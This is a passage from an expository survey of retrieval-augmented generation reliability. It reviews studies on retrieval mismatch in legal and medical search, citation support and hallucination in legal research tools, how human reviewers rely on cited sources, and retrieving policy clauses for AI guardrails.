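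Contracts contain even more near-copies than judgments. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured the share of the top k passages that don't come from the document containing the answer, which they call document-level retrieval mismatch. A standard embedding search of 362 documents had a mismatch above 95 percent on questions about non-disclosure agreements.

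One question was whether the agreement of a company called Evelozcity let the recipient independently develop similar information. The top result was the heading of another company's agreement. Under the right clause, the duty of confidentiality doesn't cover information developed by people who had no access to the secrets. That clause doesn't name Evelozcity, so nothing in it identified the company once the software had cut the agreements into pieces of 500 characters.

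The mismatch therefore comes partly from how the software prepared the documents. Reuter and colleagues tested four types of document and found that adding a short summary of the agreement to each passage roughly halved the mismatch across them. The choice of k also affects the figure. They tested values up to 64, and if an agreement fills only 20 passages, at least 44 of the top 64 must come from other documents.

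A passage from the right agreement may still be useless. When Reuter and colleagues used summaries that followed legal experts' instructions, the search for the Evelozcity clause found the right agreement but returned only its opening lines. For a question about one contract, however, the passage must come from that contract. Another company's agreement may contain the same rule, even in identical words, but it can't establish what Evelozcity's agreement allows.

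### When embeddings beat word matching

Zheng and colleagues built two tests from questions instead of citations. Bar Exam QA uses questions from past US bar exams and practice exams. Each question describes an invented dispute and asks about one legal issue. A law student researched each past exam question and chose a passage that supported the right answer. For the practice exam questions, the relevant passage is the explanation in the answer key. Housing Statute QA uses yes-or-no questions about eviction and other housing law. Legally trained researchers had recorded the statutes that contain the answers.

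The questions in Bar Exam QA and Housing Statute QA share few words with their relevant passages. A bar exam question might describe a neighbor, a fence and a period of twenty years, while the passage that answers it states the general rule on acquiring land by long use. On a word-based similarity scale from 0 to 1, the questions and their relevant passages averaged 0.07 in Bar Exam QA and 0.09 in Housing Statute QA. The averages were higher in two older legal datasets whose queries come from judgments, at 0.27 in COLIEE and 0.26 in CLERC.

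The table compares BM25 with E5-large-v2, an embedding model, by recall in the top ten results. For Housing Statute QA, a retrieval counted as successful if it found at least one of the recorded statutes.

| Dataset | Query | BM25 | E5-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Exam QA | Exam question | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Housing Statute QA | Question about one state's law | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| COLIEE | Text of a judgment | 38.1% | 32.7% |
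| CLERC | Text of a judgment | 11.8% | 6.8% |

The embedding model did better than BM25 on questions but worse on text from judgments. Courts often restate the rule from a case they cite in similar words, which helps BM25. Query length may also explain part of BM25's lead, since E5-large-v2 accepts at most 512 tokens and the COLIEE queries average more than 6,700.

LegalPincite's results fit this pattern. Rampisela and colleagues used three neural models to reorder the top 50 results of a word-based search, and all three made the order worse. For finding single paragraphs, nDCG@10 fell from 0.625 to 0.456 when LegalBERT reordered the results by embedding similarity. But nobody had trained these models for this task, and LegalBERT is old, so the result is stronger evidence about those models than about embeddings in general.

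The 7 percent recall for bar exam questions probably understates how often the search found something useful. Zheng and colleagues point out that case law restates common rules many times, and a passage that states the right rule counts as a miss if it isn't the labeled passage. Recall was much higher for housing law, where the search covered only the relevant state's statutes.

Retrieved passages raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the housing questions by 23.5 percentage points, whereas they had slightly lowered accuracy on the medical questions. A likely reason is that a model learns far more in training about common medical conditions than about the details of each state's eviction law. A search that often returns distractors can still help when the model hasn't learned the answer in training.

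The strongest evidence from law for embeddings comes from Zhao and colleagues. They had a language model write 532 questions based on real Canadian cases, some in a layperson's voice and some in a lawyer's. Three final-year law students and a paralegal then looked for the relevant decisions with their usual legal research tools. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 found 45 percent of these decisions in its top ten results, while the best version of BM25 found 19 percent.

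The collection was easier to search than a real one because it contained only 1,117 documents, 588 of which were relevant to at least one question. Before extra steps such as reranking, the embedding searches did better on questions in a lawyer's language than on those in a layperson's.

### What the first expert labels missed

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the labels were complete. Only one person had labeled each question. Labelers were told to choose the best sources, at first no more than ten, and to finish four questions in about 40 to 80 minutes. An unlabeled decision might therefore still be relevant. For 30 questions, the legal experts read the documents returned by three of the best search systems and added the relevant ones to the labels.

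nDCG@10 rose substantially for all three systems because many high-ranking documents previously counted as errors were relevant. Recall did not rise in the same way. Each newly accepted document adds to the set that every system has to find, so it can lower the recall of a system that missed it. The order of the systems stayed much the same, with the systems based on Gemini and the legal embedding model Kanon 2 close together and Qwen slightly behind. This is limited evidence that incomplete labels are safe for comparing systems, since it covers only 30 questions and three systems.

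After the review enlarged the set of labels, the decisions the experts had found in their original research had much lower recall than before.

Some of the search results were still plainly wrong. One person asked what could happen to a former partner who kept breaking into their home, and how to stop the break-ins. Two of the systems returned a passage about police officers who entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both involve entering a home without consent, but the passage is about what the police may legally do during an investigation.

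The experts took more than an hour per question on average to read the documents from three systems, longer than Zhao and colleagues had expected. The time required helps explain why so many legal tests rely on citations or a single labeled passage.

### What each percentage counts

The table shows the main results as mismatches, so a higher figure is worse in every row. For the bar exam and Canadian case law, the figure is 100 percent minus recall.

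| Test | What counts as a mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | A passage in the top 16 that supports no must-have statement | 78% of passages |
| Medical questions | A question with no relevant passage in the top 16 | 31% of questions |
| EU judgments | A query with a paragraph outside the relevant set that is closer in wording than any relevant one | About 67% of queries |
| Non-disclosure agreements | A returned passage from the wrong document | Over 95% of passages |
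| Bar exam, E5-large-v2 | A labeled passage missing from the top ten | 93% of labeled passages |
| Canadian case law, Gemini Embedding 2 | A labeled decision missing from the top ten | 55% of labeled decisions, on average |

These percentages can't be averaged or ranked, because a single search can get a different score on each measure. In the address search, three of the five returned passages were distractors, which is a mismatch of 60 percent by the medical study's first measure. By its second measure there was no mismatch, because the list contained a relevant passage. A test like the one on EU judgments, but with similarity in place of word overlap, would count the search as a mismatch because a distractor outranked every relevant passage. If the company's own rules are all in one document, two of the five passages came from elsewhere, which is a document mismatch of 40 percent. One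 of the three relevant passages was missing, which is a mismatch of 33 percent by the measure used for the bar exam.

The 78 percent figure from medicine is the closest measure of the share of retrieved passages that an expert would reject, because experts read every passage it covers. The nearest legal figure is the 28 percent of paragraph pairs for which neither EU law expert answered yes. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. The medical experts looked for specific facts that would answer a question, while the legal experts looked for another statement of a rule already in the query, which is the kind of match that similarity search finds most easily.

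## Using retrieved passages to ground claims and inform human reviewers

The medical experts read 16 passages per question, but people who use an oversight tool usually see only an answer with a few citations. They can easily overlook that a retrieved passage may be irrelevant, that a cited passage may not support the answer, and that an answer with support may still be false.

### From a citation to a true claim

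Retrieval is weak evidence that a passage is relevant. In the medical test, experts found that only 22 percent of the retrieved passages supported any fact the answer needed.

A relevant passage may also fail to support the claim that cites it, because relevance depends on the question and support depends on the specific claim. In an example from *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the question was about the effects of sports on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business. One document covered about four parts of the question and received the highest relevance grade, but it gave no support to an answer sentence saying that COVID-19 had disrupted training and sponsorships.

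A passage can also support a false claim, as the company's outdated policy on couriers does. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable. The cited authority must also justify the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case and the status of the source.

The search about the customer's address can illustrate four ways grounding fails. Suppose the customer's account isn't protected, so the right answer is "allowed".

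| Failure | What the tool writes | What it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant citation | "Not allowed" | Rule on disclosing data to other customers |
| Relevant passage that doesn't support the claim | "Delivery firms count as processors" | Clause on sharing data with processors |
| Supporting passage left unused | "The rules don't cover delivery firms" | Nothing, although the search returned the definition |
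| True claim with a worthless citation | "Allowed" | Delivery FAQ |

A better search would not fix all of these. If the search returned the definition but the language model did not use it, the error came from the model. GPT-4o failed to cite about half of the relevant passages in the medical test.

### Why a right answer can still defeat an audit

As GPT-4o's results in the medical test suggest, an audit that checks only the answers can miss true claims with worthless citations.

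Suppose a tool gives 100 answers. Ninety are true, but only 40 of those cite a passage that supports them. An auditor who already knows the right answers will report 90 percent accuracy, but a reviewer who doesn't know them can confirm only 40 answers. The citations for the other 50 true answers don't help the reviewer distinguish them from false ones, so the reviewer has to research those questions from scratch or take the answers on trust.

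The 90 percent figure also doesn't reliably predict how well the tool will work after the rules change. If the model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches whichever passage looks closest, a new company policy may not change its answers. A customer who complained about the disclosure would also receive the delivery FAQ as justification, even though it doesn't permit the disclosure.

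### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three RAG tools that the two dominant US legal research companies were selling to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The researchers registered 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't pick them after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

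The researchers scored the answers by hand. They first decided whether an answer was correct and, if it was, looked at its sources. A correct answer was "grounded" if its key claims cited legal documents that supported them, "misgrounded" if it misstated a source or cited one that didn't apply, and "ungrounded" if it cited nothing for its key claims. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. Another labeler, who had only the written instructions, agreed with their final label on 85 percent of 48 sampled answers (kappa = 0.77).

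| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, which helps explain why many of its answers were incomplete. Nearly half of the rest were hallucinated. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave the tool more chances to make a mistake and the lawyer more to check.

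The hallucination rates combine false answers with correct but misgrounded ones, so they don't measure bad citations alone. They also use a stricter definition of grounding than computer science usually does, where an answer is grounded if it agrees with the documents the search returned, even if those are the wrong documents. An answer that accurately repeated a retrieved law from the wrong state would be grounded under the usual definition. Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded, and a tool that checks conduct against binding rules needs the same standard.

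LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues argue that this was true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. A citation could meet that standard even if the document was irrelevant to the question.

One error shows how embedding similarity can produce a real but useless citation. When asked about notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI described a real case that another judge had decided. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the short court order used the word "judge" nine times. Magesh and colleagues think these overlaps put the order close to the question in the embedding space.

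In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave a false answer that the case it cited supported. The answer was that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case was real and no court had overturned it, but it described the old standard.

Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out cases marked as overruled. If so, it gave no citation for the claims that most needed checking.

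### What newer legal tools score

More recent tests use different questions and tasks, so they can't show whether the 2024 rates have fallen. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in legal AI research generally, where new evaluations appear slowly and each covers particular tools on a particular task at one point in time.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports the most favorable results. It compared three specialist legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers working without generative AI on 200 US legal research questions in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who had written it. The specialist products were 78 to 81 percent accurate and ChatGPT 80 percent. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers 69 percent.

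Vals AI also scored the sources separately. The specialist products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on sources, on average, although their accuracy was about the same, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. On a question that required a survey of all 50 states, both ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but cited only a handful of public sources, which the graders considered inadequate.

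These scores may overstate how well the industry's products perform. Companies chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication, no LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters product was tested, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer.

Newer survey tools from the two big companies did worse on a harder task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Westlaw's tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the existing provisions, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI found just 29 percent of the provisions, although 69 percent of its "yes" answers were right. Asked whether Alaska can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes and cited unrelated sections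 of the law.

The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months a year compiling these laws, but it was incomplete. STARA, a research tool that some of the study's researchers had helped develop, found self-employment assistance programs or laws in five states that the lawyers had missed. Its accuracy rose from 83 to 92 percent after corrections of this kind. Afane and colleagues made these corrections only for STARA, so the commercial tools' scores may also be somewhat too low.

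### Whether cited passages support the answers

TREC's 2025 test measured support directly, using general web questions rather than legal ones. For 17 questions, NIST assessors compared each sentence of an answer with the first passage it cited. They gave 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Weighted precision is the average score over the citations, while weighted recall is the average over all sentences, including those with no citation. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one sentence without a citation has a weighted precision of 0.75 and a weighted recall of 0.50.

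Research teams submitted more than 50 sets of answers. The best had a weighted recall of 0.84, and the median was 0.41. Poor retrieval can't explain all of the gap, because in one task the organizers gave every team the same ranked list of passages, and recall still ranged from below 0.3 to 0.84. The systems differed in what they wrote from the passages and which ones they cited.

The set of answers with the best support was the least complete of the 20 sets that assessors checked for completeness by hand. It contained only 6 percent of the facts they had identified as vital for each question. The most complete set contained 39 percent and had a weighted recall of 0.36 for support. A tool can score well on support by writing little and staying close to its sources, so an oversight team that buys a tool for its citation scores should also ask for completeness scores.

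### Checking citations with a language model

Comparing every sentence with its source takes people a long time, so developers often give the job to another language model. Upadhyay and colleagues also used GPT-OSS 120B to judge whether the cited passages supported the answers. It ranked the systems in much the same order as the human assessors did but gave higher scores. For the set of answers in the middle of the human ranking, weighted recall was 0.68 by the model's judgments and 0.41 by the human assessors'. A team using the model's judgments to estimate how many citations were sound would have greatly overestimated the number.

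The problem gets worse when a system uses a similar model to filter its own citations before anyone evaluates them. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports support scores for systems that used variations of one approach. In a TREC report-writing task, an automatic judge gave the filtered systems scores of 0.97 to 0.99. In a task with human assessors, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks had different questions, so the judge may not account for the whole difference, but *Insider Knowledge* acknowledges that filtering citations this way is circular.

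A model that can search for the sources itself has a better chance of finding bad citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, took excerpts from real legal briefs, altered some of the citations, and added model-written statements about court rulings. A GPT-5 agent with access to a legal database found 84 percent of the bad citations, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 55 percent. Together these figures imply a precision of about 41 percent, so roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms that a lawyer would have to investigate.

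The agent caught 83 percent of the citations to real cases that didn't support the claim but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers, partly because page information is hard to get outside commercial databases. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it averaged more than 15 steps per excerpt, so checking a long document can be expensive. Newer models may do better.

RAND, a policy research institute, tested a similar skill in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a set of claims about published reports and asked language models to judge how faithful each claim was to its source. The models chose among six categories instead of true or false, so that the test could separate, for example, a partly inaccurate claim from one with no support in the report. Overall accuracy was between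 48 and 54 percent.

The RAND result is evidence that judging whether a source supports a claim is difficult for language models when the text is technical and the categories are fine-grained, but it is weaker evidence about search. Abdurahaman and colleagues describe the systems they tested only as baseline configurations, and they list other retrieval approaches and newer reasoning models as next steps. An oversight team may not need all six categories, since many decisions depend only on whether the source supports the claim.

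### People who check claims with passages or explanations

If neither the citations nor an automatic check is fully reliable, much depends on how a human reviewer uses the retrieved text. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that compared retrieved passages with explanations from a language model. Eighty people recruited online each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to check. Each participant saw the claims in one of five ways, such as with ten Wikipedia paragraphs from an embedding search or with an explanation ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs.

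People with only the claims were right 59 percent of the time. With passages they were right 73 percent of the time, and with an explanation 74 percent. The explanation seemed like the better aid because it took one minute per claim, while the passages took two and a half. But the explanation gave the wrong verdict for 22 percent of the claims, and on those claims the comparison looks very different:

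| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't solve this. Accuracy rose from 35 to 43 percent, which could be chance with only 16 people in each group, and people took slightly longer than with the passages alone. Having ChatGPT argue both sides reduced the errors on these claims but lowered accuracy on the others.

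Both ChatGPT and people were less accurate when the retrieved passages lacked evidence. For about 18 percent of the claims, the ten paragraphs didn't contain all the evidence needed to judge the claim. ChatGPT's explanations were right for 80 percent of the claims with complete evidence but 68 percent of the rest. One participant found only a couple of tours in the passages about the Bee Gees and still accepted the false claim that the band had toured eleven times.

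Si and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. The problem remains, though, because a reviewer may check a more reliable model less carefully.

#### Links that people rarely open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how links to sources affected the answers of 308 US adults. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Theta gave a bare answer or an answer with an explanation, three links, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

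| What Theta provided | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but most people still accepted the wrong answers.

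Participants opened at least one link in only 22 to 28 percent of cases. Some participants who didn't open links treated the links themselves as a sign of quality, and several wrote that answers with sources seemed more credible. When the answer they were shown was wrong and had no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

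All the links in this experiment led to real pages relevant to the question. If an oversight tool returned distractors instead, its answers would look just as credible, but a reviewer who opened the citations would find much less to help them correct a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't show whether sources would still reduce errors in that case.

#### Evidence on the same screen

People read much more when the text is in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 non-experts eight claims to assess. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

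Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, rather than judging the claim. They used the verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong. These figures aren't comparable with the less favorable ones from the experiment with links, because participants there had to give an answer and couldn't ask for more research. The newer experiment also can't show how much the evidence reduced errors, since everyone in it had access to the evidence.

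The type of explanation had no clear effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, but it did affect how much they read. Among people who saw only the verdict and the certainty score, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent in the two groups that also received a written explanation. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less.

Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants looked for clues anyway, and some gave more credit to documents that contained statistics. This is a reason for oversight tools to show where a passage comes from, when it was written and whether it is still in force, because reviewers who lack this information may rely on the passage's style.

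### Whether expertise helps

The participants in all three experiments were members of the public, so the results can't show how a doctor, lawyer or compliance officer would perform. An expert should be better at recognizing that a passage is about the wrong jurisdiction or the wrong group of patients, but only if they open the passage, and they can't judge one that the search didn't return.

Court filings show that professionals don't always open their sources. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations. People without lawyers wrote some of them, but attorneys wrote others, and several told judges they had lacked the time to check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases leave out the many lawyers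 who do check, but they show that the wish to save time, a main reason for using these tools, works against verification.

Experts miss things even when they work carefully. The Labor Department's lawyers overlooked provisions in a survey that it was their job to conduct, and the attorneys in the 1985 lawsuit study were satisfied with searches that had found only a fifth of the relevant documents.

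### Accurate sentences that mislead

Even a reviewer who checks every citation can come away with a false belief. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a 2025 position paper, argues that AI answers can mislead patients even when every sentence is accurate and comes from a real source. The paper analyzes current systems' answers to many questions on subjects such as disputed diagnoses and the safety of medical procedures. It finds that the systems take facts out of context, leave out important sources and reinforce patients' misconceptions.

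Suppose a patient asks whether a procedure is safe, and the answer accurately quotes a hospital's true statement that serious complications are rare. If the next paragraph of the source says that complications are common in people with the patient's heart condition, the quotation will still mislead the patient. A clinician would probably ask about heart conditions first, but a system that searches only for text similar to the question may never look for information about them.

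A patient who asks about the dangers of a treatment will tend to get passages about dangers, because those are the most similar to the question. If the treatment is safer than the alternatives, accurate passages can still leave the patient more worried than the evidence justifies. Removing invented facts wouldn't solve this problem, so the position paper recommends changing how systems interpret their sources and display answers.

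The address search can mislead in the same way if the customer's account is protected. A reviewer who checked each sentence of the answer against its citation would find every sentence supported, and would approve a disclosure that the missing exception forbids.

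## Checking conduct against a policy with retrieved clauses

Missing a single passage, like the exception in the address search, usually does more harm in a policy check than in answering an ordinary question. A search for the usual dose of a common drug can miss most of the textbooks and articles that give it and still return the answer. But a policy may state an exception only once, and if the search misses that passage, no other passage will contain the exception.

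### What a verdict depends on

To judge an action, a reviewer needs the rule, the definitions of its terms, any exceptions, and the version in force at the time. These can be far apart. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) describes workplace handbooks in which a procedure in section 12 can depend on an authority from section 4, a deadline from section 9 and a template from section 18. A question about the procedure will resemble section 12 but may share few words with the other three.

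A reviewer can show that an action broke a rule by citing that rule, as long as no exception applies, but to show that it broke no rule, the reviewer has to consider every clause that might forbid it. If a search returns five clauses, the reviewer can conclude at most that those five don't forbid the action, unless someone has also estimated how many relevant clauses the search misses.

### The chance of finding every clause

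Suppose a verdict depends on four clauses, and the search finds each one with a probability of 0.9. If the misses are independent, the search finds all four only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), even though its average recall is 90 percent. To find all four in 95 percent of cases, it would have to find each clause with a probability of about 0.987.

In practice, the misses are unlikely to be independent, because some questions use the policy's own vocabulary and others don't. If the search finds every clause for half the questions, and finds each clause with a probability of 0.8 for the other half, the average is still 0.9, but the chance of finding all four clauses rises to (1 + 0.8⁴)/2, or 70 percent. If the search finds either all four clauses or none, the same average gives a 90 percent chance of finding all four.

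Dependence between misses can also lower the share of searches that return the full set, because the clauses compete for the same k places in the results. If each of the four clauses is missed 10 percent of the time and no search misses more than one, 40 percent of searches miss a clause and only 60 percent return the full set. A developer who doesn't know how the misses are related can only say that the share lies between 60 and 90 percent. For ten clauses, it would be 35 percent if the misses were independent, and anywhere from 0 to 90 percent otherwise.

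A test of AI customer-service agents shows how misleading it can be to assume that a search misses each document independently. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built a simulated bank with 698 documents about its products and procedures. The 97 tasks need 18.6 documents on average. Using an embedding search, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57 percent of the needed documents. If every task needed that many documents and the misses were independent, it would find them all less than once in 10,000 tasks, but it completed 18 percent of the tasks correctly. Some tasks need far fewer documents than others, one document can lead an agent to the next, and an agent may sometimes succeed without having seen everything. The calculation is a reason to be cautious about average recall, but developers have to measure directly how often a tool returns every needed document.

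### Better search without better answers

Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, studied questions about AI policy. They used AGORA, an archive of 947 laws, regulations and standards on AI that researchers had divided into 7,893 passages. Their search model, ColBERTv2, represents each passage with multiple vectors, so compressing a passage into one vector can't explain its failures.

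They trained the model further on 127 queries, for which people had labeled the top 20 passages as relevant or irrelevant, and tested three tuned versions on 50 other queries. The table shows the tuned version that did best on one measure, mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. A query scores 1 if that passage comes first and 0.5 if second.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
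|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Recall in the top 5 | 22% | 29% |
| Recall in the top 10 | 35% | 38% |
| Recall in the top 20 | 59% | 48% |

Mean reciprocal rank ignores everything after the first relevant passage, so a search can score a perfect 1 and still miss an exception stated in a later one. Recall fell in the top 20 passages, which are the ones the language model in this system received. The labels may explain part of the fall. People had labeled only the untuned model's top 50 results for each test query, so a tuned version received no credit for finding a relevant passage outside those results. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that this favors the untuned model.

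Tuning doesn't appear to have improved the answers, either. Mathur and colleagues wrote 300 questions based on expert articles about recent AI policies and scored the answers for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested Mistral 7B, a small language model, both as released and after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

| Search | Language model | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
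| None | Mistral 7B | 0.581 |
| Untuned | Mistral 7B | 0.605 |
| Tuned | Mistral 7B | 0.580 |
| Untuned | Mistral 7B with preference training | 0.601 |
| Tuned | Mistral 7B with preference training | 0.559 |
| None | GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |

Mistral did no better with the tuned search than with no search. The differences between the Mistral rows are small for a test of 300 questions, so the safest reading is that tuning brought no visible benefit, rather than that it did harm.

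GPT-5.4 did far better without any documents, but it is a much larger model, and Mathur and colleagues didn't test it with the retrieved passages. Its score therefore doesn't show that retrieval is useless. The questions also came from public articles about public laws, some of which GPT-5.4 may have seen in training. Having seen them wouldn't help it with a company's private policy or a recently changed clause.

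#### How the searches failed

Some failures occurred because the archive lacked the needed document. For example, one question was which section of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 creates AI research institutes. The archive didn't contain that act, so the search returned the acts from earlier years, which are very similar to it. The model without preference training sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law.

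Other passages came from the wrong jurisdiction. The archive had nothing on the public sector's role in AI adoption in South Korea, and a search for it returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia. The language model then described their contents as South Korean policy. A question about Virginia returned a bill from West Virginia, even though the text of each indexed passage included metadata, such as the name of the issuing authority, that distinguished the two states. Tuning made such errors less common but didn't eliminate them.

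Queries with several conditions also returned poor results. One asked how organizations "other than" major governmental bodies had used pilot programs, and the first three results all came from a US president's executive order. Another named two laws, one from Arizona, and the top result was a Utah law the query hadn't mentioned. A policy check usually has several conditions too, such as who acted, on whose data, for what purpose and on what date.

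A policy researcher reviewed three of the system's answers about Turkey's national AI strategy and thought one should have pointed out that the strategy doesn't mention any harms from AI. Better ranking might not fix this omission, because a reader can establish that harms are never mentioned, like "no violation found", only by checking the whole document.

### One law of 15 pages

Retrieval did much better when the collection was a single law. *HyPA-RAG* (Kalra, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated tools for employment decisions. The version it used, which included the city's enforcement rules, was 15 pages long. A language model wrote the test questions, experts refined them, and an LLM judge graded the answers from 1 to 5. Answers that scored at least 4 counted as correct.

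| What the system used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo without the law | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini without the law | 46% |
| Top 3 passages | 75% |
| Top 10 passages | 77% |
| Search settings adapted to the question | 81% |
| Adapted settings, knowledge graph and reranker | 84% |

For the adapted settings, a small classifier predicted how many passages a question needed. The system then chose k and how many times to reword the query. Adapting these settings to each question helped more than raising k from 3 to 10 for every question. The knowledge graph, a list of relationships that GPT-4o had extracted from the law, gave no clear benefit by itself.

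The collection held only one law, so the search couldn't return a passage from the wrong state or act, which probably explains much of the contrast with AGORA. Even so, when Kalra and colleagues split the law at its section marks, the retrieved text supported only about 90 percent of the claims in the reference answers, and 79 percent of the system's answers were correct.

The study does not compare retrieval with giving the model the whole law, although 15 pages fit easily in one prompt. Ten passages of up to 512 tokens already make up a large share of such a short text. The results show that these models needed the text of the law, but not that they needed a search to select parts of it.

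### Searching for the rules that apply to an AI output

Some systems that judge AI outputs or users' posts first search for the rules that apply. The Contextual Policy Engine, for example, gives its language model only the top-ranked pieces of a policy, so a rule below the cut-off can't affect the verdict.

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, avoid a cut-off before the verdict by scoring each AI response against every stored policy. Their model turns the user's request and the response into a single vector, z, of length 1. It represents each policy by several perpendicular directions instead of one vector, so that different ways of breaking the same policy can all score highly. With the directions for policy p as the columns of a matrix Uₚ, the score is:

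eₚ = |Uₚᵀz|²

A policy's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of z's squared length that lies along the policy's directions. Training on labeled violations moves unsafe responses toward the policies they break, so a high score should indicate a violation and not just a shared topic. The system then uses the scores to classify the response as safe or unsafe. If the response is classified as unsafe, a language model receives the text of the highest-scoring policies and rewrites the response, and the system scores it again. PolicyMem had the best average detection rate among the systems compared on five safety benchmarks.

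The design suits a list of separate prohibitions better than a handbook with exceptions. The step that produces the verdict receives only a summary of the scores, which doesn't record which policy received which score, so it can't distinguish a high score for an exception from a high score for the rule it overrides. The model would have to learn the effect of the exception earlier, when it places the response among the policies.

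### Putting the whole policy in the prompt

The alternative, giving the language model every clause, is feasible for many policies. The handbooks in the HANDBOOK.md test run from 20 to 124 pages, with a median of about 15,000 tokens, which current models can read at once. AGORA is too long for this, with 7,893 passages that average 226 words, or about 1.8 million words in total. The number of checks also matters, because a tool that checks every message a chatbot sends has to process the policy each time. Caching the unchanged part of the prompt reduces the computation.

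Several guardrails, which are models that screen an AI system's inputs or outputs, receive the full policy text with each request. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes one that takes a list of policies and decides for each whether to reason at length. No clause is missing from the input, but the model may not use the relevant one.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rule it broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B gave that verdict in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply policies supplied in the prompt, did so in only 36 percent and still called the content unsafe in the rest. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82 to 74 percent. Lu and colleagues cite this kind of sensitivity as a reason to compare posts with past decisions instead of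 putting the policy in a prompt.

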